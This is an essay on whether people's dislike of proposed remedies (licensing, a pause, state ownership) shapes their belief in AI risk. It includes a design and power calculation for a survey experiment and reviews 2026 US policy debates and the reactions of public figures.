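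An earlier study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), ruled out solution aversion by assumption. The researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021, using the idea of individualism that Kahan applied to climate change, and found that individualism and egalitarianism were important influences on attitudes to AI. Their statistical model assumed that the benefits people expect from AI could affect their support for governing it, but not the reverse. This was reasonable for their purposes, but if opponents of regulation had exaggerated AI's benefits to justify their opposition, the model would have treated the expected benefits as a cause of that opposition.

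### Experiments with messages about AI

In a survey experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly chose a candidate's party and position, then asked people whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who supported liability.

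The experiment varied a remedy but measured voting intentions instead of belief in the risk. If the researchers had also asked participants how dangerous AI is, it would have been a rough test of solution aversion. They could then have compared the influence of the remedy with that of a party cue, because the candidate's party was randomized too.

Other experiments have varied the message about AI itself. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to read texts that presented AI's environmental effects as either good or bad, then measured their beliefs and policy preferences. Castelo and Ward tested whether an appeal to conservatives' moral values would make them less averse to AI. Such experiments can show how a description of AI affects support for policies, but not how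 a proposed policy affects belief in the danger.

### How a direct test would work

Researchers could give all participants the same forecast, for example that an advanced AI system might escape its developers' control and kill a large number of people. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Four groups would each read one proposal, for either licensing, a pause, state control or a market remedy. Under the market remedy, private insurers might cover only developers who pass independent safety tests. The fifth group would read an unrelated text of similar length.

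To avoid the problems of earlier experiments, the proposals should sound equally optimistic and have the same stated cost and effectiveness, and everyone should read that the forecasters had no part in any of them. The forecast should also describe the danger as preventable, without explaining how, so that it doesn't sound hopeless to people who read about no remedy.

The main question would be how likely such a disaster is, from 0% to 100%, if governments and companies take no further action. Researchers would ask separately how many people it would kill. They would ask about support for the proposal only after both questions.

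Researchers should measure participants' free-market ideology and opinions of all four remedies a week or two before the experiment. The polls suggest that party affiliation is a poor substitute for these measures, since many Republicans like licensing and some Democrats may distrust state control under a Republican president. Measuring opinions in advance also prevents the forecast and the proposal from influencing them.

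The table shows how to interpret the estimates of people who already disliked licensing.

| Result among people who dislike licensing | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| They give a lower probability after reading about licensing than after reading about no remedy, but not after remedies they accept | Solution aversion |
| Licensing makes no difference, but they give a higher probability after a remedy they like | Solution attraction |
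| They give a lower probability after every remedy, including those they like | Some people assumed the remedy would go ahead, or the extra text distracted them from the forecast |
| They give the same probability in every group, but oppose licensing | They disagree about the remedy and not about the risk |

### How many people it would take

The required sample depends on d, the expected difference between two groups in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people in each group is

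n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people in each group. If people's estimates of the probability have a standard deviation of 30 points, that effect is a fall of 6 points, say from 30% to 24%. Detecting an effect of 0.08, the average for climate messages, requires about 2,450 people in each group.

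These numbers are for a comparison within one party, or among people who dislike a particular remedy. Five groups of 390 Republicans would require 1,950 people, and five groups of 2,450 would require 12,250. Testing for an interaction between party and remedy doubles the number needed in each cell:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d².

Detecting an interaction effect of 0.2 therefore requires about 780 people in each cell. Two parties and five groups make ten cells, or 7,800 people in total. That is more than any of the surveys described above included, though Toscano and Stone's was only slightly smaller.

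Comparing each of the four remedies with no remedy also gives four chances of a false positive. Researchers could preregister one comparison as the main test, such as licensing versus no remedy among people who dislike licensing. Or they could lower the significance threshold for each comparison from 5% to 1.25%, but detecting an effect of 0.2 would then require about 560 people per group instead of 390.

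Researchers can gain some precision without recruiting more people by making the group without a remedy larger than the others, because all four comparisons use it. With 1,950 people, putting 650 in that group and 325 in each of the other four makes each comparison as precise as it would be with five equal groups of about 430, which would take about 2,150 people.

A null result would also be informative if the groups were large enough. With 390 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.14 standard deviations. If researchers found no difference between the licensing and no-remedy groups, they could rule out an effect of 0.2 among the people they tested, but not one of 0.08.

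## Public arguments over licensing, pauses and state control of AI

Solution aversion could divide people over AI risk, depending on who dislikes which remedy. In the United States, opposition to carbon taxes comes mostly from conservatives who favor free markets. Different groups object to licensing, a pause and state control of AI, and each proposal has critics on both the left and the right.

### Licensing and the fear of protecting large companies

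Besides the licensing bills described earlier, Congress has considered milder ones that would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring every developer to get permission. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to Crowell & Moring. Some companies that would face such rules want them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the government should have authority to intervene when companies deploy risky systems, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

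A supporter of free markets may object to any rule that lets officials decide whether a company can sell its product. Critics of corporate power worry instead that licensing protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose getting a model approved costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the annual revenue of a startup that takes in $40 million. The startup may give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that comes to serve an industry instead of the public.

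Both worries surfaced in September 2026, after Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together and sought antitrust exemptions to allow it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called this "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the largest companies, but wants the government to be tougher on them. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that outside inspectors can restrain banks only because the government can impose serious penalties.

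Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small ones. A 2026 Utah bill applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. The bill would have required them to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to obtain a license. The White House still told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but his support for AI regulation didn't stop him from winning a Republican primary.

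Republicans have also disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan revived the idea in a House draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state laws.

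By the end of November 2026, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. A conservative could oppose her bill because it regulates business, or could have opposed the moratorium because it took power from the states, without having an opinion on how dangerous AI is.

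### A pause, technological progress and China

Calls for a pause go back at least to a 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans to propose a ban, until safeguards are in place, on models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and people do less and less of the work.

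In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training, and to have outside evaluators work inside each company to check its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

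A pause conflicts most directly with a belief in technological progress. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who agrees will think that for each year of delay, many people will die who could have been saved. This belief is not obviously left-wing or right-wing, and people can hold it while also thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe.

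Some people also oppose slowing AI development because of national rivalry. Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he didn't want to surrender the American lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nationalists in both countries could therefore dislike the same slowdown because each side expects the other to benefit.

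Some populist conservatives nevertheless favor stopping the most ambitious work. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In the poll described earlier, many voters on the right also favored a pause.

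### State control and distrust of whoever governs

In June 2026, Senator Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies. The government would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. The plan comes close to state control because officials would have direct influence over what the companies build.

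Trump was also interested in public ownership. He said that a government stake could become "a partnership with the American public", and his administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel. *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50% share. Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that the administration's preliminary talks were about shares that companies would give up voluntarily. Such a small stake could earn money for the public without giving the government control.

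Libertarians object to government ownership whoever is president. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, Kimball (2026) warned against giving the government control of companies along with an incentive to make sure they never fail. From the left, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and argued that it was too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

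Some people's opinion of state control depends on who would exercise it. A Democrat who generally likes public ownership might not want the Trump administration to direct Anthropic, given the Department of War's demand for looser limits on Anthropic's models. When Joe Biden was president, The Blaze's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* urged conservatives to keep their own "information weapons" to resist "the regime". If such feelings affect belief in the risk, the same proposal might make members of either party doubt the risk more when the other party holds the presidency.

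Sanders also wanted to share AI's profits with workers, so people who reject his plan may be objecting to how it would distribute wealth. Their opposition is weak evidence of whether they expect AI to escape human control.

### What divided state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state politicians before most voters had an opinion about AI. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four triggers that can divide the parties over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to.

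The legislators disagreed more about policy tools than about the general risk. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than not too difficult to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

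This looks like agreement about a risk and disagreement about remedies, but the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The margin of error is about 16 points for the 6-point gap on risk and about 17 points for the 29-point gap on regulation. The parties therefore very probably differed on regulation, and they may also have differed on risk by too little for the survey to detect. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

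*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, also found that party affected policy preferences more than expectations of AI's effects. Between the two years, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of all officials who expected AI's overall effect to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The parties moved closer together on regulation as AI became more prominent, whereas they moved apart on warming during the Kyoto campaign.

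The state laws show how a specific remedy can change the argument. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that there was no bias in software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. One opponent denied that such bias existed. Another, representing criminal defense lawyers, called it "a theoretical potential problem" and worried that the bill would obstruct bail reform. The bill passed unanimously after the sponsor dropped the requirement and asked only for public access to information about how the software worked.

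The defense lawyers' argument resembles solution aversion, because the speaker disliked a remedy and also played down the problem. But it could equally have been a sincere comparison with the existing bail system, which the speaker considered more unfair. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, supported the bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants, so they had a financial reason to emphasize the software's faults.

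A bipartisan 2019 law in Illinois required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, lawmakers considered requiring employers to report candidates' race and ethnicity if they used only AI to choose whom to interview in person. Although the proposal had no enforcement provisions, a small group of Republicans voted against it. It would have required more of businesses than the earlier law and it also concerned racial discrimination, so it is unclear from the vote which difference mattered more.

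Two votes in Colorado suggest that a stricter remedy doesn't always divide the parties more. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results. Industry groups opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill was much more restrictive, temporarily stopping police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition tools, but it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses testified against it.

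Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure law as a first step toward stricter regulation, while Republicans may accept it to prevent stricter regulation. The study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often a disliked remedy kept lawmakers from acting on a risk at all.

### What public figures have said

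The responses to Amodei's call for a slowdown help show whether people who oppose a remedy also deny the risk. The table sorts several statements by the four attitudes described at the start: denying the risk, opposing the remedy, doubting that it will work, and distrusting the person giving the warning.

| Speaker | Position | Closest attitude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | A slowdown would surrender the American lead over China | Opposes the remedy | Asianet Newsable |
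| The Blaze, before the 2024 election | Rogue AI is science fiction, and regulation is a way to seize control of the technology | Denies the risk and opposes the remedy | The Blaze |
| Dario Amodei, on a pause in 2023 | Models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time | Doubted that it would work | Amodei |
| Eli Lifland, on a slowdown in the US alone | Safety needs many years, and the American lead is much shorter | Doubts that it will work | Lifland |
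| Dave Karpf | Racing makes harm more likely, but the industry can't restrain itself | Distrusts the speaker and doubts the remedy | Karpf |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell security products | Distrusts the speaker | The Indian Express |
| Michael Burry, investor | A slowdown helps the leading companies, and their warnings may be hype | Distrusts the speaker | Asianet Newsable |
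| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Companies that fear superintelligence can simply agree not to build it | Distrusts the speaker and opposes the regulation they want | The Indian Express |

In these statements, only The Blaze clearly denies a risk, and even it accepts that AI will probably eliminate jobs. Trump's warning about China doesn't imply that AI is safe, but he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Burry questioned whether current technology amounts to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Doubting that doesn't imply that the technology is harmless, since a less general system could still carry out a serious cyberattack.

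Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models really were dangerous, but shouldn't seek special regulatory treatment in return. He is hard to classify because this leaves open how dangerous he thinks the models are. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei perhaps the most annoying chief executive in the country, a personal attack that has little to do with AI.

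Some opponents of earlier safety rules openly acknowledge the risk. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senate Republicans had focused on innovation for two years, but that in November 2026 Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible for much technology policy, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

These examples show that someone can criticize a remedy for AI risk without doubting the danger. Lifland and Amodei both think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about a pause. The examples can't show how common each attitude is, because journalists tend to quote famous people and memorable attacks.

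### Why the critics may be reasoning soundly

The best defense of these critics is that a remedy can create risks of its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an American developer causes a catastrophe and a 2% chance that a foreign developer does, for a total of about 12%. A pause in the United States alone might cut the American risk to 6% but raise the foreign risk to 8% by letting less careful developers abroad take the lead. The total would then be about 14%, and someone who took the danger seriously would have a good reason to oppose the pause.

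The same person should support a pause in both countries if it reduced the two risks to 6% and 1%. Asking critics about an international pause is therefore a useful way to learn what they object to. Lifland's plan depends on the possibility of such a pause, while Amodei emphasizes more what democratic countries can do alone. The two can disagree about a remedy because they make different predictions about China, even if they agree about what an uncontrolled AI system would do.

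Critics also have good reason to examine incentives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was, in his view, winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown might protect its lead, and talk of powerful AI might attract investors. These suspicions are a reason to give Amodei's warning less weight, but they aren't evidence that AI is safe, and they shouldn't reduce the weight of warnings from people who own no shares in AI companies.

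Sacks's challenge is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Suppose two companies are building superintelligence, with a 10% chance of disaster if both continue, 9% if one stops, and 2% if both stop. A company that stops alone loses its business and makes the world only slightly safer. A sincere executive would therefore keep working and ask for a rule that binds both companies. An executive who wanted to weaken competitors might ask for the same rule, so we can't tell from the request alone whether an executive is sincere.

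A company's motives are easier to judge when it acts against its own interests. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei says the evaluators have started work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but argues that AI companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. A company that only wanted to avoid outside control would be less likely to say this, although it might still favor rules that suited it.

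The White House reached a voluntary accord with leading companies in September 2026. Amodei says the accord called for steps like his own across the industry. Someone who dislikes government regulation might welcome such an agreement, while Karpf's argument about penalties implies that it would accomplish little, but the two could still agree on how great the danger is.

### Why a quotation can't reveal a motive

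Suppose a senator says, "These warnings are exaggerated, and licensing would destroy our startups." The senator could have said this for any of three reasons. The senator may have studied the evidence, found it weak, and opposed licensing because the benefits seemed small. Or the senator may have disliked licensing first and then looked for faults in the evidence, which would be solution aversion. The senator might also believe the warnings privately but think that casting doubt on them is the best way to defeat the bill.

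The senator's speech isn't enough to identify solution aversion, because it doesn't show what the senator would have said if the proposed remedy had been different. The Blaze dismissed rogue AI immediately before it attacked regulation, but that order doesn't help either, since writers often don't state their conclusions in the order they reached them.

The same difficulty applies to people who emphasize the danger. Ackerman may favor nationalization because he thinks AI is extremely dangerous, or his dislike of powerful technology companies may have made the danger more convincing to him. The second would be solution attraction, but we can't tell from his article which explanation is right.

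A long public record is better evidence of whether someone is solution-averse than a single quotation. Amodei had worked on AI's risks since at least 2016 but says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, so he rejected a remedy without denying the problem. A politician who dismissed AI-enabled cyberattacks when the remedy was licensing, but stressed them when the remedy was restricting chip exports to China, would be a more likely case of solution aversion. Even then, one would have to rule out new information, a change in party strategy, or a sincere belief that foreign attackers are more dangerous than American companies.

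### Whether to present the evidence before a remedy

If people judge a warning less fairly once they know it leads to a remedy they dislike, a speaker could present the evidence first and discuss remedies later. No experiment described here has tested this for AI risk.

Amodei's September essay shows the limits of presenting the evidence before the remedy. He described his two main reasons for concern, faster self-improvement and a cyberattack by a group of AI agents, before he listed his three steps, but many critics still questioned his motives. They already knew that he ran an AI company and had supported regulation, and putting the evidence first could not make them forget it. Campbell and Kay also point out that people may guess the remedy when a speaker doesn't mention one.

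Governments can follow the same order over several years. In January 2026, Amodei proposed starting with laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Disclosure would give the public better evidence before anyone had to decide on stricter measures. But the White House opposed a transparency bill in Utah. Opponents of regulation may reasonably expect a disclosure law to lead to stricter rules, as some of its supporters hope. Waiting for evidence could also take too long. By September, Amodei was urging companies to set standards voluntarily because "passing laws can take time", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

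Another approach is to present several remedies together. A listener who dislikes licensing might prefer legal liability, stricter export controls or insurance requirements, and would have less reason to resist evidence of the risk. But as in the geoengineering experiment, the approach might reduce disagreement without raising average belief in the risk.

People can also manipulate an audience by choosing which remedies to list. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a temporary ban was far more popular when the alternative was no regulation than when the alternative was mandatory standards. A supporter of licensing could list it beside state control to make it look moderate, while an opponent could list it beside voluntary standards to make it look extreme. Listing more remedies doesn't make a presentation neutral if the same person chooses them all.

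The more serious objection is that evidence-first presentations can hide a remedy's drawbacks. Suppose a campaigner persuades an audience that AI might cause a catastrophe, collects their signatures for a pause, and only later reveals that the pause could delay medical treatments. People who feel deceived may distrust the next warning, with good reason. They need to know the drawbacks of a pause before deciding whether to support it.

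A speaker can avoid this by discussing the risk separately from the remedies. The speaker would tell the audience at the start that remedies and their costs will come second. The audience would first hear how likely and how severe the harm might be if nobody acted, preferably from someone with no stake in a particular policy. Supporters and critics would then describe several options, including doing nothing, before anyone asked the audience to choose. This wouldn't persuade someone who distrusts every expert involved, but it would let a person who hates licensing say so without also having to argue that AI is safe.
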